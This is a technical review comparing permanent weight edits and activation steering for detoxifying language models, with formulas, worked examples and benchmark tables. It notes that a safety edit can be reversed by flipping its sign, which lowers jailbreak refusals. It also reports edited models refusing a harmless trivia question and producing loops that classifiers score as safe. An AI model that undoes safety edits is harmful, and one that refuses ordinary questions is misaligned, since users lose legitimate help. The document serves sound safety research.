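# Permanent weight edits and inference-time activation steering for detoxifying language models

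## What does it mean to detoxify a model through its weights or its activations?

A large language model extends a text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). A sampling procedure picks one, and the model runs again on the longer text. Developers train these models on huge quantities of writing from the web, including slurs and insults, and the models can produce the same language, sometimes after a harmless opening. Detoxification means trying to reduce that tendency. The usual methods are to filter the training data, train the model further on examples of preferred behaviour, or screen the finished text.

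Two other methods take less compute and act on the inside of an existing model. A permanent weight edit changes the model's stored parameters once, without ordinary retraining, and so affects every later run. Activation steering leaves the parameters unchanged and alters the intermediate results the model computes as it runs.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the design in a way that suits both methods. A token first selects its own vector from an embedding matrix: a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model, tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. A long series of blocks then works on it. Attention blocks bring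 in information from earlier positions in the text. MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, which some papers call feed-forward networks) process one position at a time. Neither kind overwrites the stream. Each block reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, so that at the end

final stream = token embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs.

An unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a last step converts the scores into probabilities. Each block adds its output to the stream, so whatever an early block adds stays there unless a later block cancels it.

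The only matrices that can add to this sum, called the writing matrices, are the token embedding, the output projection of each attention block and the down-projection of each MLP block. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, also count the positional embedding, in models that have one, and any output biases. Changing these matrices can sometimes do exactly what a steering step does.

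The matrices are weights, which are stored in a file and stay the same from one run to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes from the weights and the text at each token. For example, the output of an MLP block is a weighted sum, m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, in which the vectors v come from the down-projection and stay fixed, while the coefficients m depend on the text. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined such vectors in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Some vectors pushed the output towards swear words when the coefficient was positive and towards unrelated, harmless tokens when it was negative. Others did the reverse. Toxic wording therefore depends on both the stored vectors and their coefficients, and one can intervene on either.

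### Finding a toxicity direction

Both methods require identifying what to remove. Researchers usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that an activation further along that direction carries more of the concept. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on steering as a way to adapt models, relies on only a weak form of the hypothesis, that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work in practice.

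The simplest estimate of such a direction is a difference in means. A researcher collects toxic and non-toxic texts, runs the model on all of them, records the activations at a chosen layer (at the last token, or averaged over tokens), and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(toxic) − mean(non-toxic)

Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, did this with 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral prompts per dataset.

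In a toy example, each activation has only two numbers. If activations average (3, 1) for toxic texts and (1, 1) for non-toxic texts, then the difference is v = (2, 0), and toxicity lies along the first coordinate. For a new activation of (2.5, 4), subtracting v gives (0.5, 4), and subtracting half of v gives (1.5, 4). The number multiplying v is the steering strength. The second coordinate, whatever it stands for, stays at 4 in both cases.

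In practice, the subtraction picks up everything that differs between the two sets of texts, not only toxicity. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, took 500 samples from a toxicity dataset, split the differences between GPT-2's toxic and non-toxic activations into separate directions, and looked up the vocabulary tokens closest to each. The two strongest directions matched profanities, and the next two matched topics such as politics and news. The average activation, which matched commas and words like "the", is also part of the raw difference, so subtracting the whole difference removes some of the model's grammar along with the profanity.

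Toxic language also comes in many forms, and a single average may blur them. *CausalDetox* (2026) raises this objection to using one global direction, and computes a separate direction for each input from the most similar examples. The direction also varies by layer. When Duan and colleagues extracted the strongest direction at each layer of Qwen3-0.6B, several middle and later layers gave swear words, but the first layer gave tokens such as "selected" and the last gave "Broadcasting". Neighbouring layers sometimes had almost identical directions, but distant layers often did not. Duan and colleagues read this as a sign of several distinct toxic directions.

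Different samples of prompts can give a consistent direction that still doesn't represent the behaviour it is named after. The clearest evidence comes from research on refusal rather than toxicity. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's activations for harmful requests that it refused with those for benign requests that it answered. Even tiny random subsets of the prompts gave nearly the same direction as the full sample, with an average cosine of 0.96 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). But when both sets of requests were benign and only the refusal differed, the new direction had a cosine of about 0.10 with the old one. The first direction had mostly captured the difference between harmful and benign requests rather than refusal itself. A toxicity direction could have the same problem, because it also depends on which texts are contrasted.

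### Two targets under one name

Papers use "detoxification" for two goals. One is to reduce toxic wording, such as continuing an ordinary sentence with a slur. The other is to reduce compliance with harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to build a weapon. A model can meet either goal without meeting the other, since it can politely explain how to make a poison or use abusive language while refusing.

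The literature often treats toxicity and safety failure as the same problem. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) explicitly treats "safety failure" and "toxicity elicitation" as two views of one problem. That makes sense for a survey of attacks, since an attack that gets past a model's safety training may produce either. Combining them is riskier when interpreting the results of an intervention. One built from contrasts between rude and polite sentences is fitted to wording and won't necessarily make the model refuse more. A model that does refuse more may still swear when continuing a story.

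Beniwal and Singh used toxicity datasets as prompts but scored the responses with two safety classifiers, Llama Guard and PolyGuard, whose categories also cover violence, self-harm and privacy. Before any intervention, the two classifiers' flag rates on the same responses differed by 25 to 40 percentage points. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, Llama Guard flagged 0.4% of responses and PolyGuard 28.2%. After edits to attention blocks, one rate could fall while the other rose. Beniwal and Singh's explanation is that PolyGuard also penalises refusals and evasive answers, while Llama Guard does not. If so, whether an edit succeeds can depend on the classifier's definition of harm.

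### What the toxicity scores measure

Most experiments on toxic wording start from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 English sentences from the web. According to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), its makers drew 25,000 sentences from each of four toxicity bands and split each one into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers discard the original continuation, let the model write its own and pass the result to a classifier. Many use only a "challenge" subset of 1,199 prompts especially likely to draw out toxic text.

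ParaDetox contains more than 10,000 English pairs, each made up of a toxic sentence and a neutral paraphrase. Its original purpose was to train and test systems that rewrite rude text. The pairs are also useful for estimating a toxicity direction, because both sentences say roughly the same thing, so topic should largely cancel out when the two are compared.

Studies that use the same datasets can still score toxicity differently. The original classifier was Perspective API, an online tool that rates how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Its scores were used to compute two statistics from 25 continuations per prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores above 0.5. Many later studies instead report a toxicity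 rate, the share of all continuations that a classifier labels toxic; *GAPS* (2026), a paper on gated steering (in which a test on the running text determines whether or how strongly to steer), uses ten continuations per prompt and a classifier built on the RoBERTa language model. Duan and colleagues score only the first ten tokens, using a third classifier, Detoxify.

These numbers measure different things. Suppose each continuation of a prompt has an independent 5% chance of being toxic. The toxicity rate is 5%, but the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is about 72%. A drop from 40 to 20 in one paper can therefore be compared with the same drop in another only if both use the same statistic, classifier and prompts.

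Classifiers also make mistakes, and they make more of them on machine-generated text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) compared Perspective with the researchers' own judgements on 100 human-written documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs. Agreement was 88% on the human text and 80% on the GPT-2 text. The samples are small and GPT-2 is old, but the lower agreement on model text is a concern for anyone scoring a model whose internals have just been altered.

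### Why nonsense can pass as clean

A toxicity classifier responds to signs of abuse. A string of random tokens contains few such signs, and an empty string contains none. *GLaM* (2021), which describes an earlier Google language model, gave empty continuations a toxicity of 0.0 because Perspective needs some text to score, so a model that wrote nothing would have received a perfect toxicity score.

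An edit can lower a model's measured toxicity while making its output incoherent. Before editing GPT-2, Uppaal and colleagues remove the frequent-word component from the toxic-minus-non-toxic difference. With that step, toxicity fell from 48.0% to 26.8% and the sentences were still readable. Without it, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but the model followed "The quick brown fox" with "urchin" and what looks like a garbled species name, and ended another sentence in fragments of code. Beniwal and Singh likewise attribute the zero toxicity they measured after their harshest edit of Llama 3.2 to incoherent output.

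The usual safeguard is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(token | all tokens before it)).

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In the GPT-2 case, perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, was 29.7 for the original model, 32.5 for the careful edit and 94.9 for the broken one.

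"Perplexity" refers to two different tests. In the WikiText version, the altered model predicts a fixed text written by people. This detects general damage to language modelling but can miss problems that appear only when the model generates text. It is also an easy test for gated steering, since a gate that works properly should leave steering off for an encyclopedia article. In the other version, the model writes the text and a language model, often a separate one, scores it. This detects incoherent text but gives good scores to dull repetition, because a phrase repeated five times is very easy to predict the sixth time. Duan and colleagues therefore also check for repetition by measuring how varied the two- and three-word sequences are.

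General benchmarks cover some of what perplexity leaves out. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and Uppaal and colleagues average seven other tests of reading, reasoning and common sense. A stable score suggests that the intervention has not removed much of the model's knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the model still writes well, because choosing an answer does not require writing a coherent paragraph.

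A toxicity score alone is nearly worthless for choosing between the methods, because either can reach almost any toxicity level if applied strongly enough. A useful comparison tests both on the same model and prompts. The methods can be tuned to equal toxicity and compared on text quality, or tuned to equal text quality and compared on toxicity.

The choice between a permanent weight edit and activation steering depends on five points. The first two, how much toxicity is removed and how good the text remains, should be considered together for the reasons above. The third is reversibility. An operator can turn steering off between two requests, while undoing an edit requires the original weights or an exact record of the change. The fourth is combination with other changes, because a developer who wants less toxicity usually wants truthful or concise answers too, and two interventions in the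 same residual stream can interfere. The fifth is control after release. Everyone who downloads the edited weights gets the edit, but steering is applied by the software that runs the model, and whoever runs that software can leave it out.

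## How does a permanent weight edit lower toxicity?

Editing a model's weights produces a new checkpoint, the file of parameters that the software loads when it starts. The matrices keep their shape, so each token takes as much computation as before. The model uses the changed weights on every run, even for harmless requests, though their effect there may be tiny. The editor sets the strength of the change before saving the file, and users have no setting to adjust it afterward.

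Permanent weight edits are appealing in large part because they add no overhead when the model runs. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 papers on methods that need no gradient-based training. Its overview lists extra deployment overhead for all twelve methods that change activations, and none for ProFS, the only listed method that edits parameters.

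ProFS, Model Surgery and DINM, all from 2024, edit the model's MLP blocks. An MLP block outputs the sum m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where each v is a stored vector and each m is a coefficient that depends on the text. ProFS deletes part of each vector. Model Surgery changes the weights that produce the coefficients. DINM retunes the vectors of a single layer with a few steps of gradient descent. The original tests used GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and other models that are now old. Research from 2025 and 2026 has corrected some of the early claims.

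### ProFS: deleting directions from the stored vectors

ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) is the edit from the GPT-2 example in which careless subtraction turned a fox into an urchin. Uppaal and colleagues start from pairs of texts. In each pair, one text continues a Wikipedia sentence normally, and the other is a variant that a language model wrote when pushed toward toxicity. Some of these supposedly toxic variants are harmless.

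The model reads N pairs. At each layer due for editing, the activations for the toxic texts become the rows of a matrix X⁺, and those for the non-toxic texts become the rows of X⁻. Subtracting one from the other gives a difference matrix:

T⁰ = X⁺ − X⁻

Its rows still contain some of the average activation μ (the mean of the rows of X⁻), which carries punctuation and function words. The next step removes each row's component along μ:

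T = T⁰(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²)

Here I is the identity matrix. Singular value decomposition then finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of T as possible, ranked from strongest to weakest. ProFS takes the first k of these, d₁ to dₖ, as the toxic directions, and builds a projection matrix from them:

P = d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + … + dₖdₖᵀ

Finally, it edits the layer's down-projection W, which Uppaal and colleagues call the MLP value matrix:

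W_edited = (I − P)W

Suppose the only toxic direction is (1, 0). The edit then changes a stored vector (3, 2) to (0, 2) and (−1, 4) to (0, 4). Whatever coefficients a text produces, the weighted sum of the edited vectors adds nothing to the first coordinate. This orthogonalises only some of the writing matrices, so attention blocks can still write along the toxic directions, as can the MLP blocks in layers that ProFS does not edit.

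The reasoning behind these steps is a simple model of what an activation contains:

toxic text: x⁺ = a⁺μ + toxic part + context part + noise

non-toxic text: x⁻ = a⁻μ + context part + noise

If the two texts share a context, subtraction cancels it. Projection removes μ, and the decomposition can separate the toxic part from noise because only the toxic part recurs across pairs. Real pairs share their context only partly, so some of the strongest directions may represent ordinary topics. The choice of k, the number of directions, therefore matters, and Uppaal and colleagues warn that a poor choice can badly damage the model. An automatic estimate mostly suggested two or three directions, but after cross-validation they used two for GPT-2 and ten for every other model.

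The edit changes only the middle and upper layers, because edits there removed the most toxicity with the least damage. The exact range is unclear. In the main text, edits start at layer 11 for GPT-2 medium and layer 15 for Mistral 7B, but the appendix gives layers 15–24 and 20–32, respectively.

Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that uses gradient descent to make the preferred text in each pair more probable relative to the other. ProFS used 500 pairs and DPO used 2,000. In the table, toxicity is the Detoxify score on the challenge prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, perplexity is measured on WikiText-2, and the last column is the average over seven benchmarks. Each cell lists the values for the original model, DPO and ProFS, in that order.

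| Model | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.00 / 36.36 / 26.83 | 29.70 / 29.86 / 32.50 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 42.45 / 36.42 / 30.40 | 7.49 / 7.52 / 7.99 | 64.23 / 65.32 / 63.59 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.45 / 23.96 / 26.03 | 8.22 / 8.38 / 8.83 | 63.59 / 63.66 / 63.23 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.47 / 45.31 / 43.49 | 14.67 / 14.37 / 13.83 | 51.57 / 51.55 / 51.80 |
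| GPT-J 6B | 45.31 / 43.67 / 37.36 | 13.24 / 13.96 / 14.53 | 51.92 / 52.46 / 52.48 |

ProFS reached lower toxicity than DPO on four of the five models. The exception was Mistral-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral. ProFS lowered toxicity by 21 points on GPT-2 but only three on OPT. Benchmark averages barely moved, but perplexity was higher after ProFS than after DPO on every model except OPT. The comparison was not matched, so some of ProFS's lead may reflect a stronger intervention. On GPT-2, Uppaal and colleagues also tested Toxification Reversal, a steering method that needs two passes through the model, and measured 27.94% toxicity, about the same as for ProFS.

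ProFS compares better with DPO when data are scarce. With 50 pairs, ProFS reduced GPT-2's toxicity to 30.64%, while DPO left it at 47.38%. Computing the edit from 500 pairs took 16 seconds on one graphics card, while DPO took 187 seconds. ProFS is also robust to wrong labels. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in half the pairs, toxicity was 28.15% after ProFS. After DPO it was 51.40%, higher than in the unedited model.

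Swapping the labels of a pair turns its row in T into the negative of that row, but the singular directions depend only on TᵀT, where the two minus signs cancel. The average μ also changes, but very little, because toxic and non-toxic texts have nearly the same average. The calculation therefore doesn't show which end of a direction is toxic. ProFS deletes the whole axis and does not push the model towards politeness.

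Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step. In a simplified model with one linear layer before the output, the first DPO gradient is an average of terms built from toxic and non-toxic activations, so it contains the toxic directions mixed with noise. In GPT-2, they found that far more of the actual first gradient lay in the ProFS subspace than chance would predict, especially in later layers. This explains why ProFS and DPO suppress similar words, but the analysis covers only the first of DPO's many training steps.

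GLOSS, the main successor to ProFS, replaces the separate set of directions for each layer with one shared set. As Duan and colleagues describe it, the algorithm extracts candidate directions at each layer, scores them by their overlap with toxic vocabulary, and keeps those with high scores. It then merges these into a single subspace by principal component analysis and projects that subspace out of the MLP weights. The vocabulary check addresses a weakness of ProFS, which takes the strongest k directions regardless of what they encode.

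*GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) reports lower toxicity than ProFS with this approach. The shared subspace made up less than 1% of the dimensions of the activation space, and the control projected out random subspaces of the same size. Applying the projection at every layer at once could seriously harm the model, which is consistent with Uppaal and colleagues' decision not to edit the lower layers. These results come from developers of a competing method, so they are weaker evidence than an independent replication.

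Si and colleagues, who developed none of the methods being compared, found that methods acting inside a model tend to improve truthfulness and reduce bias but often lower its general usefulness. Their category includes both ProFS and activation steering, however, so this overall finding can't show which of the two does more harm.

### Model Surgery: changing which neurons switch on

In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) intervene one step earlier in the MLP. They first train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, on comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe predicts each comment's label from the last block's activations, averaged over all tokens. It correctly classified 89.75% of comments it had not seen. Its weights for the toxic class give a direction w, which serves the same purpose as a difference in means.

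The next step is to choose what to edit. In Llama 2, each coefficient m depends on how well the incoming activation x matches one row r of a matrix called the gate projection. Wang, Yue and colleagues look for the rows that point most directly away from w. These belong to neurons that usually stay quiet when the text is toxic. They then add a multiple of the probe direction to each:

r_new = r + αw

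Although α is permanently fixed, the edit's effect varies with the input because the edit changes the dot product of row and activation from r·x to r·x + α(w·x). If the text is toxic, w·x is large and the quiet neurons switch on, which moves the block's output away from the toxic region. If the text is a maths problem, w·x is close to zero and almost nothing changes. Wang, Yue and colleagues found that activations on prompts from several general benchmarks were nearly perpendicular to the probe.

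In Llama 2 7B they changed 16,384 of the 352,256 gate rows, or 67 million parameters, about 1% of the model. The toxicity score on the RealToxicityPrompts challenge set fell from 51.4% to 5.17%. On ToxiGen, a dataset built around implicit hate speech, it fell from 79.1% to 39.9%. The average over four capability tests went from 35.9 to 34.9:

- GSM8K (school mathematics): 14.6 to 14.4
- BBH (reasoning): 39.0 to 37.7
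- MMLU (subject knowledge): 41.7 to 41.7
- TydiQA (questions in several languages): 48.1 to 45.6

WikiText perplexity rose from 6.10 to 6.53. None of these tests measures the quality of the edited model's continuations of toxic prompts.

DPO did nearly as well as the edit on RealToxicityPrompts, at 8.50%, and kept slightly more capability, with an average of 35.6. It did much worse on ToxiGen, at 68.7%, and took 6.9 hours to train, while the edit took half an hour. DPO removed far more toxicity in this experiment than in any of Uppaal and colleagues' tests. The models and data differ, but the gap suggests that whether a method beats DPO depends heavily on the DPO training. A steering baseline, which subtracted a toxicity probe from the last block's output, reached 15.9% toxicity but cut average capability to 21.6.

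The edit also lowered toxicity from 46.9% to 7.67% on Mistral 7B and from 43.5% to 11.8% on Llama 2 70B. The Mistral result can't be compared with ProFS's 30.40%, because the unedited model's toxicity on the same challenge prompts was 46.9% in one paper and 42.45% in the other.

Replacing the probe with a random direction left toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts at 41.2%. Adding the real probe to randomly chosen rows lowered it to 15.0%, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on careful row selection. Subtracting the probe from the rows most aligned with it only lowered toxicity to 34.8%. Row selection matters more on ToxiGen, where random rows left the score at 74.5%.

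A prompt about a woman berating a man in public illustrates how hard α is to choose. Wang, Yue and colleagues saw no change in the continuation for any value from −3 to 0.5. At 0.7, the word "pig" disappeared from "sexist pig". At 1.0, the man became a "suffering male" and a "suffering male artist", which is not toxic but is odd. At −5, the model produced a long string of accusations. Anyone with the weights can therefore reverse the edit. For refusal, a separate behaviour, the edit raised the rate at which Llama 2 Chat refused jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around safety training) from 64.6% to 77.4%, and the reversed edit lowered it to 49.5%.

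### DINM: retuning one layer on one example

The third method, from *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), aims instead to stop the model from complying with harmful requests, which is mostly what the paper means by toxicity. Its benchmark, SafeEdit, combines 540 harmful questions, such as where to sell stolen art, with 48 attack prompts designed to get the model to answer. The questions fall into nine categories.

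DINM, short for Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring, needs one attack, one unsafe response to it and one safe response. The model reads both responses, and the method picks the layer where their activations lie furthest apart:

toxic layer = the layer ℓ with the largest ‖h_safe − h_unsafe‖₂

It then tunes only that layer's MLP down-projection, for a handful of gradient steps, and leaves the rest of the model frozen. The loss has two terms:

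L = c × L_edit + L_keep

L_edit is the negative log-probability of the safe response to the attack, so it falls as that response becomes more likely. L_keep measures how far the model's predictions on an ordinary question differ from the original model's, and c balances the two terms. Because DINM uses gradients, it is closer to very small-scale fine-tuning than ProFS is. Si and colleagues exclude gradient-based editing from their definition of training-free methods.

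The headline results are large. On attacks that differed from the editing example in the question, the attack prompt or both, the average share of safe responses rose from 43.51% to 86.74% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 47.30% to 96.84% for Mistral 7B. But DINM also appends a sentence to every query, telling the model to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the two components separately. For the hardest case, a new question with a new attack, the percentages of safe responses were:

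| Model | Neither | Added sentence only | Weight edit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 21.15 | 55.33 | 52.17 | 77.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.70 | 74.81 | 60.60 | 93.59 |

On both models, the added sentence alone lowered toxicity more than the weight edit alone. A permanent edit normally adds no computation at inference, but the added sentence does, because the model has to process its extra tokens with each query.

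The edit also lowered Mistral's score on a trivia test from 51.24 to 47.53 and its summarisation score from 16.43 to 13.01. When asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court, edited models usually responded with an apology and a statement that they had no opinions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the safe response in the editing example, and also report that models edited with DINM tend to repeat sentences.

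Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose that DINM erases toxicity from the weights, while DPO and supervised fine-tuning only route activations around it, though they call this mechanism hypothetical. A probe measured 2.72% less toxicity in the edited region of Mistral and no shift in the activations entering it. DPO and fine-tuning showed the opposite pattern. The lack of a shift follows from DINM's design, because changing a layer's last matrix cannot affect what enters that matrix for the same text. The 2.72% reduction is also small compared with the doubling of the safe response rate.

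Later work makes a single toxic region less plausible. In 2025, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* examined four models, including Mistral 7B and GPT-2 medium, and traced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect to toxic neurons. The rest came from shifts spread across all MLP neurons. This is consistent with Wang, Zhang and colleagues' claim that DPO works by shifting activations. But if toxicity depends on so many neurons, erasing one region is unlikely to remove it.

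### What happened when others re-tested DINM

The most serious correction is that safety scores can count repetitive, meaningless output as safe. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, ran DINM on six models, from Llama 2 7B to Qwen3 8B, and checked for repetitive output as well as unsafe output. On 50 test attacks, with one fixed learning rate and ten editing steps, unsafe responses almost disappeared. But after editing, Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 7B answered almost entirely in loops, such as repeating the word "Car", which a safety classifier labels as safe. Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification, and only Qwen2 7B avoided it to any noticeable degree.

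With lower learning rates, Mistral repeated itself less, but more of its responses stayed unsafe. Dong and colleagues therefore count both unsafe and repetitive responses as failures and choose the settings that minimise the total for each model. Their detector catches only extreme repetition, so it would miss other kinds of damaged text.

Even with tuned settings, successive edits did not reliably make models safer. SafeEdit scores come from a model edited on one example, but a developer would want to fix many problems in the same checkpoint. Dong and colleagues applied ten edits in a row and tested all ten attacks after each one. Failures fell steadily only for Llama 2 7B. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B developed severe repetition, and on Ministral 8B the edits interfered with each other and unsafe responses increased. Qwen2 7B held up until the ninth edit. A dependable method should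 work in any order, but the study tested only one, and another might have gone better.

For most of the models, an edit made with English examples also gave little protection when Dong and colleagues translated the attacks into eight other languages, including Hindi, Thai and Chinese. Qwen2 7B was again the main exception. Dong and colleagues tested only DINM and one fine-tuning method, so their results are not evidence that ProFS or Model Surgery fails in the same way.

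## How does activation steering lower toxicity?

Activation steering often starts from the same difference in means as a weight edit, but it leaves the checkpoint unchanged. At each steered token, the software running the model changes an activation at a chosen layer before passing it to the next layer. The simplest methods apply the same change to every text, while gated methods first check whether the text needs any.

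### Adding a constant vector

ActAdd (Activation Addition) and CAA (Contrastive Activation Addition) both add a fixed vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αr, where r = mean(non-toxic) − mean(toxic)

Here h is the activation, α is the steering strength, and r is the toxicity direction with its sign reversed. ActAdd originally computed r from a single pair of contrasting prompts, while CAA averages over many pairs.

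In the earlier toy example, toxic texts average (3, 1) and non-toxic texts (1, 1), so r = (−2, 0). With α = 1, steering moves a typical toxic activation to (1, 1), as intended. But it also moves a typical harmless activation to (−1, 1), where neither kind of text normally lies, so the later layers receive an unfamiliar input. A projection like the one in ProFS instead sends both original activations to (0, 1).

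### DeStein: a separate push for each attention head

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, and its output projection combines their results. DeStein, a method designed specifically for detoxification, adds a vector to each head's output before that projection (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *DESTEIN*).

Much of the work in DeStein is preparing the example pairs. For GPT2-large, Li and colleagues generated 10,000 unprompted texts with the model, scored them with Perspective API and kept the 500 most toxic. GPT-4 then rewrote each one respectfully with the same meaning. Li and colleagues dropped pairs in which the model assigned one text a much higher probability than the other, because the difference might then represent fluency rather than toxicity. This filtering addresses the same kind of contamination that ProFS handles by removing the average activation. Finally,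 they added a short toxic or non-toxic cue to each text, which they found gave better vectors.

Averaging the differences over a random subset of pairs gives a vector z for each head. Li and colleagues also train a linear probe per head to tell toxic from non-toxic activations, and use its accuracy on held-out pairs as a weight:

h′ = h + (probe accuracy) × αz

With α set to 0.38 for GPT2-large, a head whose probe is right 95% of the time receives 0.36z. A head whose probe is right only 50% of the time still receives 0.19z, so the weighting reduces steering on uninformative heads but doesn't eliminate it.

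On 10,000 RealToxicityPrompts prompts, half of them toxic, DeStein lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.557 to 0.203 and toxicity probability from 0.567 to 0.061, the lowest values among the seven detoxification methods compared. The perplexity of the generated text, measured with a slightly larger model of the same family, rose from 27.3 to 37.8. This is a clear loss, though every other method had higher perplexity. DExperts, which combines the model's predictions with those of two auxiliary models, had the next lowest toxicity probability, at 0.089, but a perplexity of 74.4. DeStein increased generation time by 14%, compared with 246% for DExperts.

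Results on larger models varied:

| Model | Toxicity probability, before / after | Perplexity of generated text, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.590 / 0.160 | 18.1 / 25.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.550 / 0.170 | 17.7 / 29.2 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.661 / 0.382 | 16.1 / 33.3 |
| MPT 7B | 0.500 / 0.157 | 14.0 / 17.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.560 / 0.190 | 17.0 / 20.3 |

OPT 6.7B was the most resistant, as it was to ProFS. The Llama 2 13B result is the most informative because Li and colleagues also fine-tuned that model on non-toxic text, which gave a perplexity of 20.4, almost the same as with DeStein. The fine-tuned model's toxicity probability was 0.440, more than twice that with DeStein. This is close to a matched comparison, although it compares steering with ordinary fine-tuning rather than with a permanent weight edit.

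### Damping neurons and fitting affine maps

AurA, from *Whispering Experts* (2024), turns down the MLP neurons that respond to toxic text. It gives each neuron an AUROC score, the probability that a random toxic text activates the neuron more strongly than a random non-toxic one. A score of 0.5 means the neuron carries no information about toxicity, and 1 means it separates the two kinds of text perfectly. For every neuron above 0.5, AurA rescales the activation m:

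m′ = 2(1 − AUROC) × m

A neuron with a score of 0.75 loses half its output, and one with a score of 1 loses all of it. The scores set the strength of the damping, so there is no α to tune. If a neuron is inactive on some harmless text, multiplying its output changes nothing, whereas adding a constant would.

Linear-AcT both rescales and shifts. For each coordinate i of an activation it learns an affine map:

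h′ᵢ = ωᵢhᵢ + βᵢ

One form of activation steering transforms toxic activations to match the distribution of non-toxic ones, including its spread, which adding a constant vector cannot change. Suppose a coordinate has the values 2, 4 and 6 on three toxic texts and 0, 1 and 2 on three non-toxic ones. Subtracting the difference in means, 3, gives −1, 1 and 3, while the map h′ = 0.5h − 1, where h is the original value, gives 0, 1 and 2. An operator can apply the map partially by mixing the original and transformed activations in a chosen proportion. LinEAS, a later version of this method, trains the maps for all layers together.

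### PID-AcT: a correction that builds up across layers

If a method steers several layers using vectors computed from the unsteered model, the vector for layer 11 will repeat some of the correction already made at layer 10. Sequential methods avoid this by steering the earlier layers first and then measuring the remaining difference. Mean-AcT, which adds a difference in means, and Linear-AcT both have sequential versions.

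Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, argue that the remaining difference never quite disappears. In control theory, ActAdd and Mean-AcT are proportional controllers, whose correction is proportional to the current error. A heater that works this way settles slightly below the target temperature, because at the target it would give no heat at all. Engineers usually fix this by adding an integral term, which accumulates past errors, and a derivative term, which damps overshooting. Applied to Mean-AcT, the result is PID-AcT. At layer k it adds the vector

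u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

where r(k) is the difference in means that remains at layer k and the three K values are fixed gains. If the remaining gap along some direction is 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 at three successive layers, then gains of 1, 0.1 and 0.05 give a correction of 0.5 + 0.16 − 0.005 = 0.655 at the third. Nguyen and colleagues prove, for an approximate model of how errors pass between layers, that the integral term cancels the part of the disturbance that steering can reach. The rest remains.

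Nguyen and colleagues use feedback only while preparing the vectors. Each r(k) is an average over training texts, so every user's text later receives the same u(k) at layer k.

The toxicity experiment used 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and averaged the results of ten runs. A RoBERTa classifier and Llama3-8B-Instruct, used as a judge, each measured the share of toxic outputs. The Wikipedia column gives perplexity on 20,000 fixed sentences, and the next column gives Mistral 7B's perplexity on the text the steered model wrote. ITI-C is a version of inference-time intervention, which pushes activations at right angles to the boundary of a toxicity classifier. Each cell lists Gemma2-2B first and Llama3-8B second.

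| Method | Toxic, classifier (%) | Toxic, LLM judge (%) | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, own text | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.17 / 5.80 | 13.42 / 15.00 | 13.98 / 9.06 | 6.68 / 5.68 | 53.10 / 65.30 |
| ActAdd | 3.96 / 5.57 | 13.43 / 15.73 | 14.69 / 9.71 | 6.67 / 5.85 | 53.00 / 65.50 |
| CAA | 1.20 / 1.82 | 5.35 / 6.70 | 14.60 / 9.40 | 6.85 / 5.50 | 51.70 / 64.30 |
| AurA | 2.12 / 1.90 | 9.04 / 8.12 | 14.18 / 9.52 | 7.04 / 6.05 | 53.00 / 65.50 |
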